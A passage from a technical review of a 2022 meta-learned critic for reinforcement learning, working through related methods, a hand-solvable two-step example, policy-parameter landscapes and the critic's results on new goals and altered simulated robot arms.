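With such a model, one could also follow dL/dθ directly and train a policy for each training goal without a critic. The critic is useful only if it works for other goals, or on a robot that the model no longer describes. The comparison with DDPG is also harder to interpret because DDPG had no model. If the meta-learned critic does better, the reason could be its training signal or the physics it learned from the model, and the experiments did not separate the two.

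### Learned losses and online meta-critics

The two-level scheme comes from work on learned loss functions. In an early example from 2018, Houthooft and colleagues used evolutionary search to find a loss for reinforcement learning. *Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle et al., 2019) replaced the search with gradient descent, in a method called ML3. A small network replaces the usual loss of a classifier, a regression model or a policy. For regression, the network receives the correct answer and the model's prediction, and outputs a number for the model to reduce. The outer loss is the model's squared error after it has been updated. In one experiment, the researchers trained the loss network on a single sine curve and tested it on ten others.

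The advantage of learning a loss over using the squared error is that the outer loss can include information that will be missing when the learned loss is used. For example, ML3 can penalise the distance between the updated parameters and the known best ones, which makes the learned loss convex even on a problem where the ordinary loss is not. The robot model in the 2022 method is the same kind of extra information.

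ML3 already had a model-based version for reinforcement learning, in which the learned loss received the whole trajectory and the goal. Bechtle and colleagues found that policies could learn from that loss without the model, and explained this by saying that the network had come to represent the model's gradients implicitly. The 2022 paper gave the learned loss the same inputs as a Q-function, to allow a comparison between them, and replaced the learned dynamics model with an analytical one. The outer gradient can also be obtained without a model. ML3 has a version that does this by using a policy that samples actions from learned probabilities and estimating the gradient from the rewards of real trajectories.

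Evaluating a learned loss after a single update tends to favour losses that work well at the start of training and poorly towards the end, as Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Online Loss Function Learning*. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found the same bias in learning rates tuned to give the best result after a short stretch of training. Over long runs, these rates did far worse than a fixed rate chosen by hand, and sometimes almost stopped progress. In an image-classification test in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), computing the outer loss after 20 updates instead of one lowered ML3's error rate only from 10.2% to 9.7%. A loss that kept adapting throughout training reached 8.4%.

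The 2022 critic's published pseudocode applies one policy update before measuring the task loss, whereas a new policy has to follow the finished critic for many updates. Starting each round from a random policy trains the critic on many starting points, but less on policies that are halfway to a goal. Raymond and colleagues would let the critic adapt on the new goal, but this test doesn't allow that because it would require the model again.

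The nearest relative among critics is the method of Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Online Meta-Critic Learning for Off-Policy Actor-Critic Methods*, which Bechtle and colleagues used as their second baseline. It keeps the ordinary TD critic and adds a meta-critic, and the policy follows the sum of their two losses. To train the meta-critic, the algorithm makes two trial updates to the policy, one with the TD critic alone and one with both critics. It then compares the resulting policies on a second batch of recorded steps:

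tanh( L_TD(policy updated with both) − L_TD(policy updated with the TD critic alone) )

L_TD is the average Q-value with its sign reversed, so a negative result means the meta-critic helped. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The meta-critic learns without a model, alongside the policy on a single task, and Zhou and colleagues did not design it for reuse on other tasks. They reported benefits for DDPG and two of its successors on various control tasks.

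The two methods differ most in how they measure progress. Zhou and colleagues measure it with the TD critic, so if that critic slopes the wrong way, the meta-critic learns to push the policy the wrong way too. Bechtle and colleagues measure it by the distance to the goal in a simulation, which doesn't depend on a learned value function.

The same chain rule can also train something much smaller than a critic. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to tune a coefficient in a policy's loss, with one batch of data for the inner update and another for the outer update.

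### What learned update rules had achieved by 2026

Other researchers have tried to learn the entire rule by which an agent learns. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to determine both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. During training, the rule developed its own substitute for a value function. It was trained only in toy environments, but it also achieved scores on Atari games that the researchers called non-trivial.

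Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature*, applies the idea on a much larger scale (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A population of agents learns in parallel, each in its own environment, and all of them use one shared meta-network to update their policies and predictions. The training process measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 added the ProcGen games and a set of three-dimensional tasks. The resulting update rules were then used to train new agents in games outside the discovery set, such as NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

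Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard tried to find a rule with less computing, using 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards come from random neural networks. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games tried. But DQN, a standard algorithm that fits Q-values by TD learning, scored higher than the new rule on all six of the human-designed games among them. DQN also beat Disco103 on four of those six, although the agents were far smaller than those for which DeepMind had developed Disco103.

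Two other studies tested Disco103 under changed conditions. In one experiment in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), the controls of a simple ball-catching game suddenly reversed. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, scoring 0.516 higher on average after the switch, but DQN scored 0.090 higher once both methods stored the same amount of past experience. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applied the rule to cooperative tasks. In a cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for agents trained with a standard hand-designed method. In short runs of a navigation task, however, a team's score rose by 1.07 while the skill of the agent trained with Disco103, measured with an untrained partner, fell slightly. There is little evidence on which way of learning such rules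 works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons before its own.

In both DiscoRL and the work of Bechtle and colleagues, a frozen network has to train a fresh agent. DiscoRL's success shows that training by the learner's progress can work on a large scale and carry over to new environments. DiscoRL also avoids some of the short-horizon problem, because each agent learned for 20 million to 200 million steps during discovery, which exposed the rule to both early and late stages of training. But an agent trained with DiscoRL still receives rewards in its new environment. The critic of Bechtle and colleagues has to train a policy without any rewards, so it must already encode what counts as progress towards each new goal. DiscoRL's success is therefore little evidence on whether a critic can extrapolate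 from four training goals to the rest of a workspace.

### The two-step example

Bechtle and colleagues support their method with an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent starts at −6 on a line and makes two moves of the same length θ. It should finish at 0, so the best θ is 3. The only penalty is the squared distance from 0 at the end. The agent's position is s1 = −6 + θ after the first move and s2 = −6 + 2θ after the second. Both methods use the critic φ(s + a)², where φ is a single adjustable number and s + a is the position after the move.

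Q-fitting comes first, without discounting. The regression target for the second move is the actual final cost, s2². The target for the first move is the critic's own score for the second, φs2². The loss is therefore

(φs1² − φs2²)² + (φs2² − s2²)²

and it is smallest when

φ = s2⁴ / [ (s1² − s2²)² + s2⁴ ]

For θ = 1, the positions are −5 and −4, and φ is 256/337, or 0.76. The paper then holds φ fixed and trains the policy on it. The critic's action gradient at a position s is 2φ(s + θ), and over the two moves this adds up to

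2φ[ (−6 + θ) + (s1 + θ) ] = 2φ(3θ − 12)

which is zero at θ = 4. The agent moves from −6 to −2 and then to 2, so it overshoots the goal by 2.

The size of φ does not affect this result, because the problem is the shape of the critic. The score φ(s + a)² is lowest when a single move lands on the goal, so the lowest-scoring move from −6 is 6. At θ = 4, the first move stops 2 short of the goal and the second ends 2 beyond it, so the two gradients cancel. The correct score for the first move is (s + a + θ)², which includes the second move.

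Now the meta-learned critic. With a step size of ½, the inner update is

θ_new = θ − φ(3θ − 12) = θ + 3φ(4 − θ)

and the task loss is (2θ_new − 6)². Suppose that θ is 0 and φ is 0.1. The update raises θ to 1.2, and two moves of 1.2 end at −3.6, for a loss of 12.96. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ_new is −14.4, and the derivative of θ_new with respect to φ is 12. Their product is −172.8, so φ should rise. An outer step size of 0.0005 raises it to 0.186. The same update from θ = 0 would now give 2.24 and a loss of only 2.3.

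If the outer loop continues until the loss is zero, then θ_new is exactly 3, which requires

φ = (3 − θ) / [ 3(4 − θ) ]

Bechtle and colleagues substitute this φ into φ(3θ − 12) = 0, the condition that the policy has stopped changing. The factor 3θ − 12 cancels, leaving θ = 3 as the only solution. They conclude that their training loop recovers the best policy at convergence and that standard Q-fitting does not.

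They draw the same conclusion about Zhou and colleagues' meta-critic. Their algebra wrongly squares two terms, but the corrected version also gives a wrong answer, θ = 4. One would expect this, because the TD critic measures the policy's progress and its own answer is θ = 4.

### Freezing the critic

The formula for the meta-learned φ contains θ, so φ changes whenever the policy does. The paper does not examine what happens when φ stops changing, although its robot experiments depend on a frozen critic. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they start from its formulas. The table gives the φ that each method would choose for a given policy:

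| θ | φ from Q-fitting | φ from meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | none |

At θ = 4, the critic's total gradient is zero whatever φ is, so no choice of φ can move the policy.

Suppose that meta-learning at θ = 0 has produced φ = 0.25 and the critic is then frozen. The first update takes a fresh policy from 0 to 3, the best policy. The next two take it to 3.75 and 3.94, and it ends at 4, the same wrong answer as Q-fitting. This is an example of short-horizon bias, since the critic is ideal for one update but wrong for a series of them. Other values of φ are no better. Any positive φ leads to 4 if the step size is small enough, a negative φ keeps moving the policy further from 4, and φ = 0 never moves it. Meta-learning reaches φ = 0 at the best policy, so the fully converged critic could not train a new policy.

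The loop finds the optimum because it recomputes φ from the model at every θ. The policy update then always equals 3 − θ, the correction given by the model. Bechtle and colleagues also plot the converged critic as a function of θ, and the curve has a single minimum at 3. No fixed, positive φ gives that curve, because the score summed over the two moves is φ[(θ − 6)² + (2θ − 6)²], which has its minimum at 3.6.

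For a fair comparison, Q-fitting should also refit φ after every policy update. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that θ = 3 is then a possible stopping point as well, because the fitted φ is zero there. With a policy step size of 0.05, the policy goes from 0 to 1.20, 1.72 and 1.88, then approaches 3 ever more slowly without passing it, taking thousands of updates to come within 0.1. A policy that starts between 3 and 4 goes to 4 instead. Q-fitting is thus much slower and less reliable than meta-learning here, but a good part of the contrast in the paper comes from recomputing the meta-learned critic while freezing the fitted one.

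A deeper limitation of the example is that no value of φ can express the true cost of both moves. Suppose instead that the critic uses (s + a + c)² for the first move and (s + a)² for the second, where c is adjustable. If the recordings vary the first move and then continue with the policy's usual θ, the final cost is (s + a + θ)², and regression fits it exactly with c = θ. The two action gradients then add up to 8(θ − 3), which is zero only at the correct value, θ = 3. With a step size of 1/16 and c refitted after each update, θ goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and on towards 3.

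This critic is also reusable, and both regression and meta-learning can find it because it can represent the problem. Regression on data from the best policy gives c = 3. When c is frozen at that value, the total gradient is 6(θ − 3), which leads a fresh policy to θ = 3 from any starting point. Meta-learning can find the same critic if the critic also has an adjustable scale and the training policies start from different values of θ, as the published algorithm requires. Only a critic with c = 3 can then take all of those policies to θ = 3 in a single update.

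Bechtle and colleagues credit the example to Fairbank (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients*, but Fairbank used it to make a different point. In Fairbank's simplest version, an agent at 5 makes one move a, with a penalty of a², and then receives a penalty equal to the square of its final position. The value function for the final position x is w1 + w2·x. With w1 = −25 and w2 = 0, it predicts the same value everywhere, so the agent avoids the penalty for moving and stays at 5. Its final penalty is 25, exactly as predicted, so regression changes nothing. The best move is −2.5, which would halve the total penalty to 12.5.

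Fairbank attributes the failure to a lack of exploration. If the agent sometimes tried neighbouring positions, it would learn that the value function should slope. Learning the slope directly would also solve the problem. Fairbank's value function has a separate form for each time step, so it does not have the defect of φ(s + a)². Exploration would not cure that defect. In the original example, the values are correct but the slope is wrong, which is a real risk of regression on narrow data.

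The two-step example therefore shows that the joint training loop can reach the best policy while it has access to the model. It does not show that the loop produces a reusable critic, since every frozen φ fails. Nor does it show that regression fails in general, since a critic with a suitable form learns the right answer by regression too. Evidence that a frozen critic can train new policies has to come from experiments with neural network critics.

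## What do landscapes over policy parameters show about a critic?

Bechtle and colleagues' first evidence from neural network critics comes from policy-parameter landscapes. These are maps in which each point is one setting of a policy's parameters and the colour shows how a critic scores that policy. The paper compares the landscapes of a fitted Q-function and a meta-learned critic with that of the true Q-function. The meta-learned critic's landscape looks right even for unseen goals, but a critic whose landscape looks right can still lead policies to the wrong parameters.

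### Drawing and reading the plots

A flat map has room for only two parameters. Bechtle and colleagues used a point mass and the policy π(s) = [θ1, θ2], which makes the same move at every step. Drawing the landscape takes four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for θ1 and θ2.
2. At each grid point, run the policy with those values and record the states it visits.
3. Add up the critic's scores along the trajectory and colour the grid point by the total. In the paper's plots, darker means a lower cost.
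4. Draw the critic's policy gradient at that point as an arrow, to show which way an update would move the parameters.

Suppose the point mass starts at (−6, 0), makes two moves of θ = (θ1, θ2) each, and should finish at (0, 0). The true final cost is (2θ1 − 6)² + (2θ2)², so the landscape is a round bowl with its lowest point at the best policy, θ = (3, 0). At θ = (1, 1), the point mass finishes at (−4, 2) for a cost of 20. The downhill direction there is (2, −1), which means taking larger steps to the right and smaller steps upwards.

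A useful critic must have its minimum in the right place and arrows that lead there. The minimum's location matters because the policy stops changing where the arrows vanish. The arrows needn't be exact, because a small enough step along any arrow within 90 degrees of the true downhill direction lowers the cost. The critic's scale and offset matter much less.

### The point-mass experiment

Bechtle and colleagues trained one neural network by supervised Q-fitting and another by meta-learning, both on a single goal from two starting states. They also computed the true Q-function analytically. They plotted all three as landscapes over the policy parameters, for the training goal and for two goals that neither network had seen.

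They report that the meta-learned critic's landscape resembled the true one for all three goals, and that on the training goal its arrows led to the best parameters from any starting point. The fitted Q-function overfitted to a neighbourhood of the training goal and did not generalise to the new goals. They compared the landscapes by eye and gave no figures for the distance between the minima or the angle between the arrows.

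A serious error can be hard to see in a landscape plot. With the critic from the two-step example, the landscape for the task above is also a round bowl, but the arrows vanish at (4, 0) instead of (3, 0). They point more than 90 degrees away from the true downhill direction only inside a circle of diameter 1 between those two points. That circle covers less than 1% of a grid running from −5 to 5 in both directions, yet every policy that follows the arrows to the end misses the goal.

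The colours of this critic's landscape give a third answer, since they are darkest at (3.6, 0). The colours and the arrows differ because changing θ changes the states that the policy visits as well as its actions. For a policy that makes the same move everywhere,

slope of the coloured surface = Σ ∇θ π · ∇a M + Σ (ds_t/dθ) · ∇s M

where M is the critic. The policy update holds the recorded states fixed, so it uses only the first sum. With the true Q-function the two agree on where the minimum is. Each of the two moves has the same true value, the final cost, so the colour shows twice the final cost and the arrows follow its exact gradient.

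Meta-training shapes only the action gradient, so a learned critic need not be self-consistent in this way. The similar colours are therefore a little surprising, but the arrows are better evidence because a new policy follows them.

### One training goal

The experiment had a single training goal, so a critic that ignores the goal can fit the training data as well as one that uses it, as in the example of five positions in a row. Each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, including w·g for the goal input g, and adds a bias b. When g is constant, the gradient for w is g times the gradient for b, so training can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the bias. If g is 0, w keeps its random starting value.

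The data alone therefore cannot explain why the meta-learned critic worked for two new goals. Part of the explanation must be the network's form, its starting weights or the way training changed them, and another random seed might have given a different result. This is less of a problem in the arm experiments, which had four training goals.

The two critics also received the goal in different forms. The meta-learned critic had it as a separate input, whereas Bechtle and colleagues gave the fitted Q-function the difference s − g. This subtraction is valid for a point mass, because moving the start and the goal by the same amount leaves the task unchanged. A new goal is therefore equivalent to a new start. For example, if the training goal is 0, starting at −6 with a new goal at 3 gives a difference of −9, the same as starting at −9 with the training goal. Using s − g probably helped the fitted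 Q-function, because it never had to learn what a separate goal input meant. Its poor landscapes show that it extrapolated badly to unfamiliar positions relative to the goal.

A difference in the data is more likely to have hurt the fitted Q-function. In the published pseudocode, supervised Q-fitting starts from one random policy and follows it through training, while meta-training draws a new random policy in every round. Bechtle and colleagues plotted the parameters that meta-training sampled, which ranged over different parts of the map before converging. Much of the fitted Q-function's map may therefore show policies unlike any in its data. A fairer test would fit Q to data from the same range of policies as meta-training.

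### Critics that take the policy as input

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) came close to that test, but with a different kind of critic. An ordinary Q-function estimates the value of actions under one policy. In the two-move task, the value of the first move depends on how large the second will be, so the old values are out of date once the policy changes. Faccio and colleagues defined three value functions that take the policy's parameters θ as an input: V(θ), V(s,θ) and Q(s,a,θ).

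V(θ) is a learned landscape over policy parameters, which predicts a policy's return from its parameters θ. To train it, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's parameters, runs an episode and stores the noisy parameters with the return. It fits V(θ) to the stored pairs by ordinary regression, then moves the policy along ∇θ V(θ). This gradient doesn't pass through the actions, so it avoids the problem of holding states fixed.

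In one experiment, an agent starts at position 1 and receives a penalty of s² + a² at each of 50 steps. Its policy is a = θ1·s + θ2. Faccio and colleagues ran 10,000 policies, with both parameters between −5 and 5, to plot the true landscape. Early in training, the critic V(θ) was accurate only near the policies it had data for. After 1,000 episodes, it was more accurate across the whole landscape. This comparison was also visual, but it shows that the accuracy of a critic trained by regression need not stay confined to a small neighbourhood of policies.

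They also ran a test similar to that of Bechtle and colleagues. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, they froze V(θ) after 100,000 time steps and used its gradient to train five randomly initialised policies without further interaction with the environment. The new policies averaged a return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy seen in training. Regression can therefore produce a frozen critic that can be used to train new policies, at least on the task it learned.

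The Swimmer policies were linear, and the test gave similar results with deeper networks only in the simplest environments. On Reacher, an arm-reaching task, all three functions failed in ordinary training, while DDPG quickly found the best policy. None of the functions took a goal as an input, so the experiments provide no evidence about how they generalise to new goals.

Another experiment suggests that it matters when the critic is frozen. Faccio and colleagues trained a critic, V(s,θ), on 100,000 recorded steps from Swimmer, in which the policy changed every 200 steps. New policies trained with the critic frozen after 7,000 updates scored 237, but those trained with a later version scored only 167. The best policy in the recordings had scored 58.

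Making θ an input also restores a missing part of the policy gradient. When the states come from recordings of other policies, the exact gradient of the average value over those states is

E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s,a,θ) + ∇θ Q(s,a,θ) ], evaluated at a = π(s)

DDPG uses the first term. The second term measures how the value changes because the policy will act differently later. Algorithms usually drop it because an ordinary Q-function doesn't take θ as an input, so it can't be differentiated with respect to θ. In the version that uses Q(s,a,θ), dropping the second term substantially reduced performance on Swimmer but made less difference on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

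The drawback of this approach is its large input. Even Bechtle and colleagues' policy for the two-joint arm has 4,610 parameters, with two hidden layers of 64 units. A policy can be described more compactly by the actions it takes in a few test states. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022) chooses these states by training them together with the critic.

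Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, built a similar description into a modern training system. Over four seeds, its average return matched or beat the strongest baseline's on every task in two series of simulated dog and humanoid tasks. They caution that these results don't isolate the benefit of giving the critic the policy. Their theory, which covers linear critics, is more relevant to frozen critics. It bounds how much the gradient error can grow as the policy moves away from the one for which the algorithm last evaluated the critic. Their theoretical algorithm re-evaluates the critic when a measure of that growth exceeds 2, whereas the frozen critic of Bechtle and colleagues is not re-evaluated as the policy changes.

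### Policies with thousands of parameters

Bechtle and colleagues drew no landscapes for their arms, whose policies have far too many parameters for a complete map. The usual substitute is a slice, which plots the return of the policies θ0 + x·u + y·v against x and y, where θ0 is a chosen policy and u and v are two directions in parameter space. A slice shows only how the return changes in those two directions, so the choice of directions matters.

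*Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) uses random directions in a network's weights and averages 10 episodes at each point. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues use the algorithm's own update as one axis and a random direction as the other, which shows whether the update improves the policy. Slices remain in use, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) draws them for agents built on language models, with success rate as the height.

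A single number can cover all the directions at once. The cosine similarity between a critic's gradient u and the true gradient v is

cos(u,v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores scale, as it should. For the flawed critic above, the cosine is 0.99 at θ = (1, 1), but −1 at (3.5, 0), which lies between the true minimum and the false one. A high average can therefore hide an error close to the solution, so one should measure the cosine along the whole path that a policy takes. How to interpret the cosine also depends on the size of the network. With 4,610 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.015 in magnitude, so even 0.1 would be far better than chance.

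Ilyas and colleagues measured this cosine for PPO and TRPO, which estimate the policy gradient from sampled actions and returns instead of a Q-function's action gradient. On a simulated humanoid, they compared gradients estimated from the usual 2,000 or so recorded steps with a reference gradient estimated from 10 million. The cosine was low and fell further as training progressed. It was sometimes zero or negative, although the agents continued to improve.

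Their slices also show that a landscape can mislead. The true return looked jagged with few trajectories per point but fairly smooth with many, so the roughness was mostly sampling noise. They also drew the surrogate objective, the function that PPO and TRPO optimise in place of the return. It matched the return early in training, but later, steps that improved the surrogate often lowered the return. For PPO, this happened even with many samples. A good match at one stage is therefore weak evidence of a good match later, and a frozen critic has to be accurate throughout training.

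### Rough and fractal landscapes

Roughness can remain even without sampling noise. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) removed this noise by using deterministic policies, deterministic simulators and a single starting state. They took 600 policies from training runs of three standard algorithms, applied 1,000 different single updates to each, and measured the returns. Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how much one update could change their returns. For some, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. The cause was usually a sudden mistake. In a walking task, for instance, the failing policy earned reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it stumbled and the episode ended.

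Rahn and colleagues also measured return along straight lines in parameter space between pairs of policies. Policies from the same run rarely had a region of low return between them, even when they were more than 100,000 updates apart, but policies from different runs often did. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run settles on one family of behaviours. If so, a critic fitted during one run is trained mostly on data from that family, and a new random policy may start well outside it.

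For some systems the true gradient may not exist at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, considered tasks that never end. Suppose that the gap between two nearly identical trajectories grows by 5% at each step. With γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks its effect faster than it grows, since 1.05 × 0.9 is 0.945. With γ = 0.99 the product is 1.04, so the effect of a tiny change keeps growing until the trajectories are as far apart as the system allows. In general, if gaps grow as e^(λt) and λ is greater than −log γ, the theory guarantees only that

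|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C · ‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ

where J is the discounted total cost and C is a constant. In this example α is about 0.2, so making a parameter change 1,000 times smaller might make its effect only about 4 times smaller. A function that behaves like this has no slope, and its graph can be a fractal, with new detail at every scale.

Wang and colleagues estimated the smoothness of the landscape around randomly chosen policies. The pendulum's landscape was smooth. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, α was about 0.43 with γ = 0.9, and the landscape was even rougher with γ = 0.99. Hopper's landscape was nearly straight with γ = 0.8 and completely rough with γ = 0.99. On tasks with rough landscapes, a cosine with "the true gradient" means little, and the returns of the policies that a critic trains are a better measure.

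Other studies found gentler landscapes. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), the regions around good policies looked almost spherical, while directly optimising a long sequence of torques produced narrow ridges. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) concludes that landscapes depend heavily on the environment. *Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Exploration of Sparse Parameter Space* (Zhang, Deb and Mueller, 2025) mapped the space between successive versions of a policy and found that better policies often lay nearby but PPO's updates had missed them.

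A landscape's width is also hard to measure consistently. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) defines it as the size of random change at which half of 64 altered copies of a policy can no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by testing random variations, had landscapes 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as PPO's, depending on the thresholds.

The point mass has none of this roughness. Wang and colleagues note that a landscape is provably smooth if the task has a fixed length and the dynamics are differentiable, and for a point mass it is a simple bowl. The arm tasks also have a fixed length and a differentiable model, but their landscapes could still be steep. A gap that grows by 5% a step is 131 times larger after 100 steps. Meta-training must also differentiate through a simulator, which is harder for long tasks. According to *Accelerated Policy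 Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), most earlier work that did this kept to short tasks without contacts or early endings. Moving an arm to a given position is this easier kind of task, unlike walking.

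## How well did the meta-learned critic handle new goals and changed robots?

Bechtle and colleagues tested their critic on two simulated arms, a two-joint planar reacher and a seven-joint Kuka industrial arm. Policies trained from scratch with the frozen critic came close to most new goals, even when the arm's mass or length was changed. Policies trained with the baselines' critics usually ended far from the goal. On the Kuka, however, the baselines did about as badly in conditions close to those used in training as in any others, so their scores there are weak evidence about generalisation.

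A goal in these experiments is a set of joint angles, and the policy reaches it by choosing torques. The meta-learned critic solved the four training goals in fewer iterations than either baseline, DDPG or the online meta-critic of Zhou and colleagues, and its results varied least across the five seeds. Bechtle and colleagues then trained new policies with each frozen critic and scored them by the squared error in the final joint angles.

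### New goals

The reacher results are maps of the whole space of joint angles. Each square is one goal, and its colour shows the error of the policies trained to reach it, averaged over five seeds. Crosses mark the four training goals. Bechtle and colleagues report that the meta-learned critic worked across the full map. DDPG's critic overfitted to the training goals, which implies that it worked close to them, and the online meta-critic did not generalise reliably. The paper gives no numerical errors for the maps, but they are its best evidence on new goals because they cover the entire space.

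The Kuka has seven joint angles, too many to plot on a map, so the researchers sampled ten new goals around two of the four training goals. They did this by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation (the "spread" below) of 0.1 to 1.0. They trained five new policies per goal and seed, or 250 policies for each entry in this table. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Spread | Meta-learned critic | DDPG | Online meta-critic |
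|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 (0.02) | 3.43 | 4.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 (0.03) | 3.94 | 3.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 (0.04) | 5.64 | 4.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 (0.05) | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 (0.58) | 4.00 | 5.61 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 (2.63) | 3.90 | 5.54 |
| 0.7 | 2.05 (3.78) | 4.31 | 4.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 (1.92) | 4.29 | 4.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 (0.20) | 4.10 | 4.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 (0.80) | 5.03 | 7.77 |

The paper doesn't state whether the error is a sum or an average over the seven joints. If the angles are in radians, an error of 0.02 puts a typical joint about 3 degrees from its goal if the error is a sum, or about 8 degrees if it is an average. DDPG's error of 3.43 corresponds to about 40 degrees for a sum or 106 degrees for an average.

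The meta-learned critic was accurate up to a spread of 0.4 and erratic beyond it. At 0.7 the deviation is almost twice the mean, which suggests that a minority of runs failed badly. If 23% of the policies had an error of 9 and the rest were perfect, the mean and deviation would match those in the table. The error then falls to 0.27 at a spread of 0.9, although those goals are farther away on average. With only ten goals per row, a few difficult goals could cause these swings.

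It helps to compare these errors with those of a policy that ignores the new goal and stops exactly at the training goal beside it. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it is easy to calculate. If each joint angle of the new goal has independent noise, the expected error is the square of the spread when averaged over joints, and seven times that when summed:

| Spread | Stopping at the training goal, averaged | Stopping at the training goal, summed | Meta-learned critic |
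|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.67 | 0.27 |

The meta-learned critic beat this simple rule at every spread if the published errors are sums, but if they are averages, it lost at 0.1 and at every spread from 0.5 to 0.8. It won clearly on both readings only at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Its small error at a spread of 0.1 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a critic that had only memorised the training goals could have had a similar error. DDPG's critic did far worse than the rule at that spread on either reading.

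### Changed robots

Bechtle and colleagues also changed the mass and length at the end of the Kuka's arm, much as picking up a different object would. The training mass was 3.12 and the training length was 0. The table gives the lowest and highest average error over ten settings of each:

| Change | Meta-learned critic | DDPG | Online meta-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, 0 to 9 | 0.060 to 0.066 | 1.88 to 5.13 | 1.50 to 4.31 |
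| Length, 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.009 to 0.021 | 1.62 to 5.30 | 1.74 to 5.17 |

On the reacher, they varied the masses and lengths of both links and tested policies on the training task. They again show the results as maps without numbers. They report that the meta-learned critic worked reliably with heavier links, unlike the baselines' critics, and that it worked better than the baselines with new link lengths.

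The Kuka errors hardly change when the arm's mass or length changes. Either the critic generalises very well to new dynamics, or the changes make little difference to the task. The length results look odd, because the error is exactly 0.009 for the four shortest lengths and exactly 0.021 for the other six. Even a change that sounds drastic can have little effect on a task. *LeMémoire* (2026), a paper on planning in changing worlds, tested this with a gripper handling a cube. Making the cube 18.7 times as heavy moved the final positions of the cube and gripper by at most 1.4 centimetres on average. Bechtle and colleagues do not report how far a new mass or length moves the arm when the policy stays the same.

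### Why an old critic can work on a new robot

The critic learned from a model of the original arm, but two features of the method help it work with a different one. Each new policy trains on states that the changed robot visits, and a policy that reacts to the robot's position can correct for actions of the wrong size.

The two-move example from earlier can illustrate the benefit of fresh data. An agent starts at −6, makes two equal moves θ and should finish at 0. A critic that scores the moves as (s + a + 3)² and (s + a)² leads to the correct move, 3. Now suppose that a heavier agent travels only half as far as its policy commands. With the old policy, it would stop at −3. If a fresh policy trains on the heavier agent's own states, the two action gradients add up to

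2[ (−6 + θ + 3) + (−6 + θ/2 + θ) ] = 5θ − 18

which is zero at θ = 3.6, and the agent stops at −2.4. The correct command is 6, so fresh data helps here, but not much.

Feedback helps far more. If the policy depends on the position s and the critic is (s + a − g)², the policy learns to command the whole remaining distance, a = g − s. The heavier agent covers half of that distance at each step, so an agent that starts 6 away from the goal is 3 away after one step, 1.5 after two and about 0.006 after ten. The action that minimises the critic is half the size it should be in every state, but it always points towards the goal.

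This tolerance doesn't extend to an agent that travels twice as far as commanded, which would jump back and forth indefinitely between 6 on one side of the goal and 6 on the other. An even more responsive agent, or one with reversed controls, would end up farther from the goal with each step. In this example, extra mass is safer than too little, which is consistent with the reacher's success with heavier links, although the example leaves out the arm's momentum.

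The example also shows why the experiment needed another control, which was to run the original policies on the changed arms. The policy a = g − s is optimal under the critic in every state, so training produces the same policy whichever robot supplies the states. If that is roughly true of the arms too, a policy trained on the original arm would have worked on the changed one without retraining. The robustness would then come from feedback, and any critic that produced a good policy on the original arm might pass the experiment's test. Bechtle and colleagues did not report results for this control.

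### Were the baselines given a fair chance?

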